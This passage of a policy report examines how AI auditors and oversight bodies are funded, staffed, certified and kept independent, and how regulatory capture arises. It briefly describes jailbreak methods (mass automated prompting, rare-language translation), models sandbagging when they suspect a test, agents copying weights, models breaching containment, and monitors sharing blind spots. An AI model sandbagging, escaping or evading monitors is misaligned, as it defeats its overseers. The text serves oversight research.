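Money is unlikely to be the main obstacle. If six developers each had two moderately deep audits a year, at the rough minimum of $1 million per audit that Brundage and colleagues suggest, the audits would cost $12 million a year, about 4 per cent of the accounting board's fee. Creating the administrator would be harder, because it needs a law and whoever appoints its leaders would gain influence over every auditor in the industry. The SEC's recent treatment of the accounting board shows how great that influence can be.

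The Federation of American Scientists proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors and assign them to developers, funded by fees from companies that opt in. A voluntary scheme would be easier to start because developers might object less, but those with something to hide could refuse to join. The scheme would work better if membership brought a benefit, such as eligibility for government contracts, that was worth more to developers than avoiding an unwelcome auditor. The Federation also acknowledges that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence of federal agencies, which makes it harder to keep the clearinghouse neutral.

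An evaluator funded by philanthropic grants doesn't need a developer's fee, but it can still depend on the developer for access and computing power. METR, for example, has relied on donations and has also accepted free use of models and computing credits. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) treat a grant as giving an evaluator control over its resources while the grant lasts. They treat credits from a provider as giving only partial control, because the provider can withdraw them. In the twelve African evaluation projects they examined, evaluators who designed their own tests but did not control the resources to run them never achieved more than partial independence.

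Grants also end, and donors have views about which risks matter. Some have stakes in AI companies. An evaluator with a single donor depends on that donor instead of on the company it audits, so it still has a conflict of interest. Several donors with different views would help, as would grants long enough that the evaluator isn't always applying for the next one.

A government contract would give auditors a client that does not sell AI, but governments have their own interests. The Trump administration has both promoted American AI companies and tried to punish one of them, and an auditor hoping for another contract could guess which results the government would welcome. Public funding works better when funders can't interfere with the science. The US Environmental Protection Agency and the motor industry both fund the Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution, and separate committees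 choose its research and review the results. In 2000 the institute published a reanalysis that largely confirmed earlier studies linking fine particles to early death. That finding was unwelcome to carmakers, so it is better evidence of the institute's independence than its rules alone.

A trust can hold a developer's money so that the developer can't take it back. Meta funds its Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions to remove posts, through an irrevocable trust that began with $130 million. The trustees must approve ending a board member's contract. This protects members well in the middle of a funding period, but members have more reason to worry as the money runs down, because Meta decides whether to add more. A trust for AI audits could require each developer to deposit several years' fees and top up the deposit long before it ran out.

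All of these designs still need rules about auditors' other conflicts of interest. Brundage and colleagues recommend public registers of conflicts, waiting periods before staff move between auditors and developers, and limits on selling other services to audited companies. They note that many frontier AI experts own shares in the companies, so strict rules could exclude some of the most qualified auditors. Desai wants auditors to disclose commercial relationships before an audit begins, which is more useful than disclosure afterwards because there is still time to choose a different auditor.

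### A market with few clients and few auditors

Gujarat had hundreds of plants and, in the trial's first year, 42 audit firms. Frontier AI has perhaps half a dozen large developers and not many more organisations able to examine them, so every part of the Gujarat model would work differently there.

An auditor with few clients depends more on each one. The international ethics code for accountants requires extra safeguards when one listed client provides more than 15 per cent of a firm's fees for two years in a row. An organisation that audited only frontier developers would need at least seven of them to stay below that level, and there may not be seven. Large consulting firms could easily meet the limit because they have other clients, but their individual partners can still depend heavily on one client. Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $52 million in 2000, which was less than 1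 per cent of the firm's revenue but extremely valuable to the Houston partners who ran the audit. V should therefore be measured for the people who write the report as well as for their employer.

Random assignment is also less effective when few auditors are eligible. If four organisations can audit Larkfield and two of them have conflicts of interest, the draw is between the other two, and each can expect to audit Larkfield again soon. Auditors also need time to learn how a developer works, so Duflo and colleagues suggest that in complex industries it may be better to assign an auditor for longer than a year. But a longer assignment would also give the auditor and the developer more time to grow familiar with each other. A compromise would be to keep the same organisation for three years but change the lead auditor each year, which fits the advice of Short and colleagues that companies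 should require auditing firms to rotate their staff.

Penalties are less believable when there are few auditors. Arthur Andersen's collapse in 2002 left four dominant accounting firms. In 2005, prosecutors with a case against KPMG over illegal tax shelters accepted a $456 million settlement instead of prosecuting the firm, and many observers thought they feared reducing four firms to three. A government with only three qualified AI auditors would be similarly reluctant to close one. It could still impose serious penalties without removing the firm permanently, by punishing individuals, imposing fines or barring the firm from new work for a year. Reputation may also help, since everyone in a small market would hear about a false report. But Duflo and colleagues point out that even very concentrated American markets haven't kept auditors reliable without regulation.

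Re-inspection is the most promising reform in a small market, because there are few enough audits to check part of each one. At Gujarat's rate of one in five, twelve audits a year would yield only two or three re-inspections, too few to reveal which auditors were careless. A second team could instead repeat a random tenth of the tests in all twelve. This works well for requests sent to Larkfield's filter, because the second team can send them again to the same version of the model. Two honest auditors may disagree on judgements such as whether the safety team could really stop a release, so repeating those works badly. For the same reason, a bonus for accuracy would be safe only for tests with a known answer, such as finding faults that the inspectors had planted. Kalkar and colleagues rightly oppose paying auditors more for finding more failures, because that would give auditors a reason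 to exaggerate.

Better incentives for auditors might also improve their reports without making models safer, because most AI laws have no penalty comparable to cutting off an industrial plant's electricity when an audit finds problems.

There are too few frontier developers for a randomised trial to settle these questions. If a government randomly assigned three of six developers to a new audit system, chance alone would give all three more critical reports than the other three one time in 20. Hiring tools and other ordinary AI systems are numerous enough for a trial. A state could assign auditors by lot to half of several hundred such systems, let the vendors of the rest choose their own, and send a second team to check a sample from each group.

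## How do oversight bodies find and train competent staff?

An auditor with no incentive to be lenient still needs staff who can recognise a dangerous model. Few people have the necessary skills, and AI companies pay many of them far more than governments do.

### The mix of skills

The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes four experts at Britain's AI Security Institute trying to get a chatbot to tell them how to make anthrax. It refused their direct requests, so they used custom software to send it thousands of automated prompts, and it eventually gave them a list of materials and a recipe.

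Breaking the safeguard took people who understand language models, but judging whether the recipe works would take a microbiologist. If it doesn't work, the safeguard is still weak, but the danger is much smaller. A microbiologist working alone might have given up after the first refusal and reported that the chatbot was safe.

An audit of Larkfield's weapons filter would need several other kinds of specialist.

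| Skill | Question about the filter | What someone with only this skill could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Model testing | How often does an attack get past it? | Whether the answers would help anyone build a weapon |
| Security | Could a thief or an employee run the model without it? | How well it works when it is running |
| Chemistry or biology | Would the instructions work? | That a reworded request would produce better ones |
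| Audit practice | Did Larkfield follow its own procedures, and are its records complete? | That the procedures test for the wrong thing |
| Law | Did Larkfield break a legal duty, and what may the auditor publish? | Whether the technical evidence supports the accusation |

Kalkar and colleagues say that evaluation teams also need skills in interviewing and data analysis, and knowledge of the setting where people use a system. A team testing whether an AI tool is accessible, for example, should include people with disabilities and try the tool in homes and workplaces. A small organisation can't employ all these specialists, so Kalkar and colleagues would let several organisations form a consortium or hire subcontractors, provided that one of them remains accountable for the whole evaluation. Otherwise, a chemist and a security engineer working on the same evaluation could each assume that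 the other had done the difficult checks.

### Staff, budgets and pay

In June 2026 Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner responsible for technology, said that the AI Office had more than 140 staff. According to Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, over 40 of them worked in its AI safety unit, and most of those had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. A month later Stan reported that the model evaluation unit had 36 staff. The two unit figures probably refer to much the same team.

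The Office has grown more slowly than it planned. Around September 2025, Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported that it had more than 125 staff and planned to recruit another 35 by the end of the year, for a total of at least 160. In November, the Office planned to hire 53 more, according to MLex's *EU’s AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations*. But the following June, Virkkunen put the total at only "more than 140". At the end of July, Fortune (2026) reported that the Office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. In October, Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, cited a count of about 40 in the safety unit, so most of the 38 had either not arrived or gone to other units.

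The British institute is larger. It reported about 250 employees in August 2025, around 90 of them technical, and its website now lists more than 100 technical staff. The New York Times gave a total of roughly 100 employees in May 2026, but it probably counted only technical staff. The government has backed the institute with £360 million. In October it promised another £120 million, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

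CAISI, the American centre, has much less money, at $10 million a year. *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, by the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that wants more private involvement in AI oversight, puts the top of the federal pay scales at around $250,000. At that salary, CAISI's budget would pay for about 40 people, with nothing left for computers or offices.

| Body | Staff | Money | Advertised pay |
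|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | More than 140, including about 40 in the safety unit | €46.5 million ($55 million) in a 2025 comparison | $55,000–120,000, lightly taxed |
| UK AI Security Institute | About 250 in August 2025; now over 100 technical staff | £360 million in total, plus £120 million promised in October 2026 | £65,000–145,000 ($87,000–195,000) |
| CAISSI | Fewer than the British institute | $10 million a year, plus a temporary loan | Federal scales, up to about $250,000 |
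| METR | Six people embedded at Anthropic, plus others | Mostly donations | $158,000–420,000 for researchers in 2025 |

Transformer reports that technical workers at top AI companies can easily earn seven-figure packages, and that a few get hundreds of millions of dollars. *The first big winners in the race to create AI superintelligence* (Kopytoff, 2025) had already described multimillion-dollar offers. A researcher who turned down $1 million a year to spend two years at the top of the British pay scale would give up about $1.6 million. Many of the institute's staff have made this kind of sacrifice, which some call a "tour of duty".

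In a job list published in 2025, METR offered senior researchers between $276,000 and $420,000, and on its careers page it promises base salaries "competitive with top AI labs". But as a non-profit it can't offer shares, which make up much of the largest pay packages at AI companies. If METR has too few people, as Gyges argues, its base salaries are probably not the main reason.

### The call for 160 inspectors

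In September 2026, eight think tanks and dozens of experts asked the Commission in an open letter to increase its enforcement staff from 36 to 160 by 2030, according to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026). The think tank Pour Demain had already recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Christoph's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (2026), published in May. CERNAI, a research centre at the University of Pavia, describes what may be the same letter, signed by CERNAI's director, the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and several members of the European Parliament. CERNAI's summary mentions the demand that the Commission make full use of its powers, but no staffing target.

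A team of 160 would be larger than the whole AI Office was in June. In December 2024, Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, had asked for at least 200 people in the compliance and safety units. If investigating a single threat takes a dozen people, the top of the earlier estimate, 36 inspectors could run about three investigations at once and 160 could run about 13, provided they did nothing else. Three is clearly too few for half a dozen large developers and several kinds of serious risk. Whether 13 is enough depends on how much work the Office gives to outside experts.

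### What governments have tried

Britain pays its technical staff outside the normal civil service scales. The AI Security Institute's August 2026 advertisement for a *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems* offers, at the highest level, a base salary of £74,605 plus a technical allowance of £70,395. The allowance lets the government compete for specialists without raising the pay of every official in the same grade. The institute also offers early access to unreleased models and freedom from product deadlines, which may matter more to some researchers than a larger salary.

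The EU's pay scales are more rigid, but the gap in take-home pay is smaller than the gap in gross salaries. After British tax, a salary of £145,000 leaves about £89,000, or roughly $120,000. The top of the EU's advertised range is about the same before deductions, and EU staff pay a lighter EU tax on their salaries instead of national income tax. Pay alone therefore doesn't explain why Britain has recruited faster.

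Nationality rules and slow procedures probably matter at least as much. The AI Office can hire only EU citizens and is under pressure to balance its staff among 27 countries. Hiring takes months, and some candidates accept other jobs while they wait. The Office was still looking for a lead scientific adviser about nine months after applications closed. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, wanted the adviser to come from outside the EU institutions because it doubted that they already employed a scientist with the right expertise. The British institute can consider applicants of any nationality, but they need a security clearance that normally requires five years of residence in Britain.

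Oversight bodies also commonly use temporary posts. In 2024 the Commission recruited 27 "technology specialists" for the AI Office as contract agents, who do not become permanent officials. The British institute takes some people on secondment, a temporary loan from another employer. This brings in current knowledge cheaply, but the borrowed employee may expect to go back to a company the institute tests.

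Fellowships bring in younger people. GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, took 74 people through a full-time three-month fellowship in 2025. Former participants in its programmes went on to work at the US Senate and Google DeepMind, so these programmes supply staff to AI companies as well as to the bodies that oversee them. Three months is long enough to judge whether someone has promise, but too short to train a chemist to test models.

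Governments can also get expertise without hiring staff. The European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) announced a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts, who serve two-year terms and advise on risks and evaluation methods. The panel covers fields in which a unit strong in cybersecurity may lack expertise. But part-time advisers can't replace staff who read a company's records every day, and the AI Office still needs people who can tell when the panel's advice is wrong.

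Evidence on how long people stay is thin. At least two members of the AI Office moved to the British institute in 2025, according to their public LinkedIn profiles. ABC News mentions departures from CAISSI without giving a number, and the centre has repeatedly lost its director. Tours of duty reduce an institute's capacity even when they go well. If 100 technical staff each stay for two years, the institute must replace 50 of them every year. If each replacement takes six months to become fully productive, about 25 of the 100 are still getting up to speed at any time.

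At the auditing company that checked factories for Western brands, teams with a more highly trained member recorded more violations. New AI evaluators could practise on older models whose faults are already known. A trainee would get the same model, access and deadline as the original evaluators, then compare findings with their report.

### Testing whether evaluators are competent

A degree or a former job at an AI company is weak evidence that someone can find faults. METR and the British institute judge candidates partly by samples of their work. METR has paid outsiders bounties for designing test tasks and considered hiring those who did especially well. The institute gives applicants a take-home exercise and then questions them about it.

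Kalkar and colleagues want to extend this approach to working evaluators through proficiency tests, which forensic laboratories already use. The examiner prepares a case with a known answer, which the evaluator has to find. Anthropic researchers ran a similar exercise in 2025. They trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and challenged four teams to discover it. Three teams succeeded. The fourth could only query the model and had no access to its training data, so its failure is weak evidence about its competence, and a fair test must give everyone the same access.

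The test must also include enough faults to distinguish good evaluators from weak ones. Suppose a good evaluator finds each planted fault 80 per cent of the time and a weak one 50 per cent of the time. With five faults and a pass mark of four, about 26 per cent of good evaluators would fail and 19 per cent of weak ones would pass. With 20 faults and a pass mark of 14, those figures fall to about 9 and 6 per cent. Preparing 20 realistic faults is expensive, and candidates will tell one another about them, so examiners would need to keep making new ones.

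People also work harder when they know someone is testing them. Kalkar and colleagues therefore suggest hiding test cases in routine work. Houston's crime laboratory has done this since 2015, with staff preparing mock evidence that looks like an ordinary police submission. AI evaluators could be tested in the same way, with fake incidents planted in an AI company's logs. The evaluators' managers would need to know, so that nobody reported an invented incident to the public.

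Certificates for AI evaluators also need to expire. Kalkar and colleagues point to a qualification for privacy professionals that holders must renew every two years. A frontier developer may release six or seven major models in that time, so AI evaluators should probably renew more often, or at least take short tests on current models between renewals. Kalkar and colleagues note that neither the criteria nor the institutions for certifying AI evaluators exist yet.

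ISO and the IEC, two international standards bodies, have written some of the related standards, which set requirements for the organisations that would test, accredit or certify.

| Standard | Whom it covers | What compliance suggests | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 17043 | Organisations that run proficiency tests | The tests are impartial and well run | Whether a given evaluator would pass |
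| ISO/IEC 17025 | Testing laboratories | The laboratory is competent and has checked that its methods suit their purpose | Whether it is testing for the risks that matter most |
| ISO/IEC 42006 | Bodies that certify companies' AI management systems | The certifier can judge whether a company has the required procedures | Whether a particular model is safe |

Only the third standard was written for AI, but a certifier could meet it without being able to break Larkfield's filter. The standard for laboratories is more demanding than it looks, because laboratories must validate any method that is not already standard, and AI testing has few standard methods.

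### A competent evaluator can use an invalid method

A method is valid for a claim if its results are good evidence about that claim. Suppose ten evaluators run the same 500 multiple-choice questions on Larkfield's model, and all ten find that it answers few correctly. Their agreement is good evidence that they ran the test properly. It is much weaker evidence that the model can't help someone make a weapon, because that person needs help with failed experiments, which the test doesn't measure.

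In forensic science, for example, a professional board had certified American bite-mark examiners for about 40 years when the president's science advisers concluded in 2016 that their method fell far short of scientific validity. Examiners couldn't even agree reliably on whether an injury was a human bite. More training in the usual procedure would not have solved this, because the procedure had never been shown to work.

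The leading AI evaluators admit to similar worries. Beth Barnes, METR's chief executive, told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that the field was "a long way from being in the most desirable world" on the quality of evaluations. One of her concerns was that a model able to reason at length out of the evaluator's sight could suspect a test and deliberately do badly. An expert who followed the usual procedure perfectly would then report that the model lacked an ability it had.

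Validating a method means comparing its results with something closer to the real outcome. American nuclear regulators, for example, compare computer predictions of how a reactor will behave in an accident with experimental data. An AI institute could compare models' scores on a biology test with how much each model helps volunteers carry out harmless laboratory work. This would take months and cost far more than running the test, and a newer model might behave differently. Kalkar and colleagues propose that research bodies run validation studies, auditors justify the methods they choose, and the designation body decide whether the justification is good enough. They also want auditors to say when no reliable method exists.

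### Does certification come too early?

One objection is that certifying auditors now would entrench weak methods. Examiners would write questions about the methods of 2026, training companies would teach those methods, and auditors who had paid for the qualification would have a reason to resist better ones. Bite-mark examiners, for example, kept their credentials long after other scientists raised doubts about their methods.

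Certification also excludes people who can't afford it. A graduate student who finds a new way to bypass a filter may have no money for courses or exams, while a large accounting firm can certify 50 employees at once. A 2015 White House review of American occupational licensing found that licensing usually raised prices and that most studies showed no clear improvement in quality. California's ban on auditing without registration could have a similar effect if the state sets expensive conditions for registering.

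Kalkar and colleagues reply that the designation body could start by checking only what it can verify now, such as technical and subject expertise and documented quality management. A small auditor could meet the quality management requirement with detailed protocols and conflict-of-interest declarations, without a compliance department. The body would require validated methods only once they existed. Each designation would also cover a defined kind of work, so an organisation approved to assess AI tutors in classrooms would not automatically be approved to assess an AI system's hacking ability.

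This answers most of the objection, provided the body also removes methods that stop working. It could give each approved method an expiry date, after which auditors would have to justify using it again. Newcomers also need a way to qualify. A proficiency test open to anyone, with a low fee and no degree requirement, would let the graduate student compete with the accounting firm on equal terms. The remaining weakness of limited designation is that customers may not read the limits. A vendor could advertise that a "government-approved auditor" had examined its product without adding that the auditor was approved for other work.

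### Can AI tools fill the gap?

AI tools already do some of the work. The software in the anthrax test sent more prompts than four people could have typed, and the British institute looks for applicants willing to use coding agents. An evaluator could have a model read 10,000 of Larkfield's transcripts, then spend the week reading the 300 it flagged.

The evaluator would still have to find out what the tool had missed. If staff check a random 300 of the 9,700 transcripts it did not flag and find nothing wrong, they can be 95 per cent confident that it missed a problem in fewer than about 1 per cent of the 9,700. That could still mean more than 90 bad transcripts, which is poor reassurance if a single one could show an agent copying the model's weights. The tool may also flag transcripts wrongly, as METR's trouble with AI agents at OpenAI suggests.

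The best tools usually come from the companies being audited, so Larkfield could withdraw its model during an audit. If the model runs on Larkfield's servers, the company may be able to see the evaluator's questions and learn what the evaluator suspects. The model may also be a poor judge of itself. Arjun Panickssery and colleagues found in 2024 that language models could often recognise their own writing and tended to rate it more highly than other text of similar quality.

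A shared weakness could be worse than any deliberate interference. Suppose Larkfield's monitor and the evaluator's tool each miss one dangerous action in ten. If their mistakes are unrelated, only one dangerous action in a hundred will get past both. But if the two are the same model, they may miss exactly the same actions, and the second check would add nothing.

An evaluator can reduce these risks by using a rival company's model, or an open-weight model on its own computers. The open model will probably be some months behind the best, but no developer can switch it off or read the evaluator's questions. It would be better still to use both and have people examine the cases where the two models disagree, although models trained on similar data may miss some of the same problems.

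Automation also affects the supply of future experts. Junior evaluators learn to recognize suspicious transcripts by reading thousands of ordinary ones, and an institute would automate this reading first. An institute that stopped hiring juniors would save money for a few years, but would then have nobody ready to replace its senior staff when their terms ended.

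## How close should overseers be to AI researchers and companies?

Many of the people best able to train an oversight body's staff or criticise its methods work for AI companies, used to, or have friends who do. An overseer will fall behind the technology if it keeps away from these people, but if it relies on them it may slowly adopt their view of which risks matter and how much checking is enough.

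### What overseers gain from researchers

Researchers often find weaknesses in models before officials do. In 2023, Zheng-Xin Yong and colleagues at Brown University translated harmful requests into Zulu and other languages that are rare in training data. GPT-4 refused nearly all the requests in English but complied with 79 per cent of them in at least one of the rarer languages. An institute in regular contact with such researchers could add translated requests to its tests within weeks.

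Research groups also invent methods that governments can use. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes how AVERI, an institute that develops AI audits, tested Google's Gemini with secret questions. The questions and the model's weights went into a secure enclave, so Google never saw the questions and AVERI never saw the weights. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own questions. AVERI's report to Google was confidential and nobody published a safety score, so outsiders have so far learned how the testing worked but not the results.

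Outside scientists can also point out a flaw in an institute's test before a company's lawyers do. Expert staff are scarce, and an institute that publishes good research and attends conferences will find it easier to recruit them.

### The EU's scientific panel

The EU has the most formal link between an AI regulator and scientists. The European Commission invited applications for its AI Scientific Panel in June 2025 (*Commission seeks experts for AI Scientific Panel*, 2025), and the 60 members took their seats a year later. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), each country in the EU or the European Economic Area should have one to three members if enough qualified people apply, and these countries must together supply at least four-fifths of the panel.

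During their two-year terms, panel members may not work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. They must also publish a declaration of interests, including relevant facts about close family. The Commission's draft required members to have no conflicts of interest at all, according to LexisNexis' *EU AI Act secondary legislation* (2025), but the final version requires only independence from providers. It sets no waiting period, so a member could join the panel straight from a developer and return to one afterwards.

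The narrower rule lets in people with useful experience, but it leaves some awkward cases. The European Commission's list of members includes Marius Hobbhahn, a co-founder of Apollo Research, which has an agreement with OpenAI to evaluate its models. The regulation doesn't specify whether an expert counts as having a contract with a company if the organisation they work for has one. The Commission must consider conflicts of interest when it assigns members to a task, so it could keep Hobbhahn away from work on OpenAI.

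The panel's strongest power is to issue a "qualified alert", a formal warning that a model may pose a serious risk in the EU. When the panel has all its members, an alert takes 31 votes. The AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether to investigate. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) explains that an alert can lead the Commission to classify a model as posing systemic risk, which gives its developer extra duties. To get documents from a company, the member leading a task needs the support of a third of the panel. The AI Office can refuse the request but must give reasons.

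The Commission chooses the members and usually decides who works on what. It can withhold an opinion from the public to protect trade secrets or the EU's "strategic interests", which is a broad exception. But members can prepare an alert on their own initiative, so the Commission can't stop them from raising a risk by not asking about it.

The AI Act scientific panel has already influenced enforcement. On 9 October 2026 it held a special meeting about models that had escaped their developers' control. By late November it had supplied questions for the AI Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The Office asked the companies to report every case in which a model had breached containment, whether any had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed. A unit of about 40 people got expert help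 quickly, although the public hasn't seen the companies' answers.

National quotas don't guarantee a mix of outlooks. According to the University of Cambridge, three current and two former members of one of its research centres sit on the panel, one of them as chair. Ten panel members belong to ELLIS, a European network of AI researchers (ELLIS, 2026). Neither group is close to a majority, but scientists from several countries may still have trained together.

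### Grants, shared tools and networks

Britain's AI Security Institute gives away Inspect, its software for building and running tests. Other evaluators use it, including Apollo Research, so one team can repeat another's test more easily. But a fault in the software could distort all their results at once.

The institute also funds outside scientists through the Alignment Project, which it launched in July 2025 with an initial £15 million for research on keeping AI systems under control. The project's backers include Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business. Their money supports work that might otherwise not happen, but it also means that companies help fund the research community that advises the institute. The institute can limit their influence by choosing the projects itself and publishing its reasons.

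The American institute took a broader approach, founding a consortium in February 2024 of more than 200 companies, universities and advocacy groups, including the leading developers, to help write guidance on testing. A large company can staff every working group, while a small charity may manage only one. Governments can also steer such a body. In March 2025, Wired reported that a revised agreement for members had dropped references to AI safety and fairness and asked members to prioritize reducing "ideological bias".

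National institutes also learn from one another. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* explains that the institutes' international network, founded in November 2024 and since renamed, now concentrates on the science of evaluation. In an early joint exercise, members tested the same Meta model and found that small differences in method could change the results. Foreign colleagues can tell an institute that its test is too easy, and they have less reason than a local company to want an easy test. This may help explain why Maggetti's study of regulators found that foreign ties mattered for independence.

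### Capture without bribery

In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues count regulatory capture only when industry has influenced policymakers and the resulting policy harms the public interest. A friendly lunch between Larkfield's chief scientist and the head of an institute is therefore not capture, and neither is a bad policy that no company wanted. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that capture also need not involve corruption.

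A company's influence over its overseer can begin with the agenda. Suppose Larkfield publishes a well-made test of whether models give dangerous chemistry advice and invites officials from the oversight institute to a workshop about it. The institute adopts the test because it has nothing better. Everyone has acted honestly, but the institute now spends its time on chemistry, where Larkfield does well, and little on the hacking ability of Larkfield's internal agents, where it does badly. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that companies like to argue about technical details because they have more data and can produce more of it.

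Officials also depend on companies for information. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that rapid innovation, concentrated resources and companies' greater knowledge all make capture more likely. Policymakers who recognize their lack of knowledge sensibly ask experts, but those experts often work for companies with an interest in the answer.

Another concern is where overseers work next. Two people interviewed by Wei and colleagues mentioned Cédric O, a former French minister known for criticising technology companies. He later co-founded the AI company Mistral and lobbied for an exemption in the EU's AI Act that would have helped it. People also move between companies, donors and government without reversing their position. *Trust but Verify*, by Ziosi and colleagues, discloses that two of its 13 writers have since joined Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work, in addition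 to the two who went to Anthropic and California's emergency office. One of its five advisers now works at OpenAI.

The evidence on whether hopes of a job make officials lenient is mixed. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found in 2018 that American patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. But in 2015, Ed deHaan and colleagues traced the careers of 336 lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission and found that those who left for firms that defend companies had generally been tougher, perhaps to show off their skill. They found weaker evidence of leniency among lawyers in Washington.

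Hoping for a job at the company they evaluate could make evaluators better at finding faults but worse at reporting them. Larkfield, for example, will probably be impressed by an evaluator who privately finds a subtle fault in its filter, and less pleased with one who publishes it.

Officials with no financial interest in a company may still adopt its way of thinking, which Wei and colleagues call cultural capture. They may defer to a famous executive, or accept that only people who build models can understand the risks. They may also spend most of their week with people who consider a safety test adequate, and stop asking whether it is. This form of capture is the hardest to detect because the officials sincerely believe their conclusions.

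The risk of capture is also an argument against putting all oversight in one government agency. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* warns that teachers, doctors, lawyers and media companies threatened by AI could all try to influence a central regulator. That is plausible, but dividing the work among private bodies gives Larkfield more overseers to choose from, and it may need to win over only one.

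### What 17 interviews found

Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024, mostly with American researchers, congressional staff and people at think tanks and advocacy groups. They asked how AI companies influence American policy and showed interviewees a list of possible methods. The table lists the methods that came up most often.

| Method | Interviews out of 17 | How it works |
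|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Companies influence which harms officials consider and how they measure them |
| Advocacy | 13 | Companies lobby through meetings, dinners and trade associations |
| Academic capture | 10 | Researchers depend on companies for money and computing power |
| Information management | 9 | Companies withhold awkward facts and publicise good examples |
| Status | 7 | Officials defer to prominent executives and engineers |
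| Media capture | 7 | Companies shape press coverage, which then influences officials |

Most interviewees expected capture to produce weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation to affect competition, although people who argue publicly about AI capture often assume that large developers want strict rules to keep out smaller rivals. Most interviewees did not think American AI policy was already captured.

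The sample is small, and the researchers found some interviewees through people they knew. They contacted nobody then working for a company that develops general-purpose models, so the companies' own account is missing. The list of methods may have prompted some answers, and the counts measure how many interviews mentioned a method, not how often companies use it or whether it succeeds. Interviewees proposed 14 different goals for AI regulation, which makes it hard to agree on when a policy harms the public interest. Because no government was yet enforcing rules on general-purpose AI, the study provides little evidence about inspectors and auditors.

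*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) reaches a harsher conclusion about the industry's influence. According to the University of Edinburgh's summary, *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*, the findings include companies hiring former policymakers and retaliating against whistleblowers and researchers. A collection of such cases shows that these practices occur, but not how common they are.

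### One social circle?

*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) sharply criticises the evaluators themselves. It maps the ties of the AI Evaluator Forum's twelve member organisations and finds that many belong to a network funded by donors from effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible and has put a lot of money into preventing AI catastrophes. Billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move among the companies, charities and evaluators.

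One of Bak-Coleman's examples is Page Hedley, who leads the evaluator Guidelight. Hedley previously advised OpenAI, worked at a Georgetown research centre and at the donor organisation Longview Philanthropy, and co-founded a forecasting institute. Bak-Coleman asks whether anyone would trust an environmental inspector with equivalent ties to BP and Shell. He also applies METR's own test of whether a reasonable outsider who knew every detail of a conflict would trust the assessment materially less.

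*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* supports part of his argument. It traced the 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards, the reports that developers publish about their models. Developers did 68 per cent of these evaluations themselves. The outside evaluators' funding came from a small group of donors, companies and governments, and was more concentrated than chance would explain. The study could count only disclosed funding.

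Neither map shows that a shared donor or a former job changed a finding. METR has belonged to this circle for years and has still published unwelcome findings about the companies' internal agents and Anthropic's risk report. Bak-Coleman would reply that the public must also perceive evaluators as independent, whatever they intend. He is right that appearances matter, but an outsider can learn more from what an evaluator has criticised than from where its board members used to work.

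In a more worrying version of the charge, quoted by Kalkar and colleagues, the Center for Democracy and Technology warns that evaluators and developers' staff share social networks and similar ideas about AI risk, which could create a "monoculture". Its members might be very strict about the risks they all worry about and barely examine the rest. Three evaluators who came to the field through fear of rogue AI could write severe reports on Larkfield's internal agents without checking whether its hiring tool treats older applicants fairly.

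The main argument for allowing overseers to have industry ties is that few other people are qualified. According to Fortune (2026), most expertise in frontier AI safety is inside the companies, though a legal requirement for outside checks could build more of it elsewhere. Someone who helped build Larkfield's monitors also knows where they are likely to fail. Excluding everyone with industry ties would make an oversight body formally more independent but easier to fool.

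Evaluators can disclose their financial interests and step aside from cases in which they have a stake. Kalkar and colleagues think this works fairly well for financial interests but less well for political or ideological commitments, which are harder to identify. Evaluators also cannot step aside from their own opinions about which risks matter most. The AI Office is developing a score for outside evaluators' qualifications and independence, but the European Commission's description of it covers financial, managerial and operational influence, not shared beliefs. Experts from 19 organisations commented on the proposal, so some evaluators helped shape the criteria by which the Office will judge them.

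Using evaluators who disagree protects better against shared beliefs. An evaluator who expects serious danger from Larkfield's agents and one who thinks such fears are exaggerated could agree on a test and, before running it, write down what result would change their minds. Psychologists call this adversarial collaboration. It takes longer than an ordinary evaluation, but a finding that both accept will persuade more people than one from either alone.

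### Lessons from nuclear inspectors

Bak-Coleman notes that the idea of embedded evaluators draws on the resident inspectors at American nuclear plants. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began posting inspectors to plants in the late 1970s and expanded the programme after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. A site normally has at least two inspectors. The plant's owner must give them an office and immediate access, and may not warn staff that an inspector is coming.

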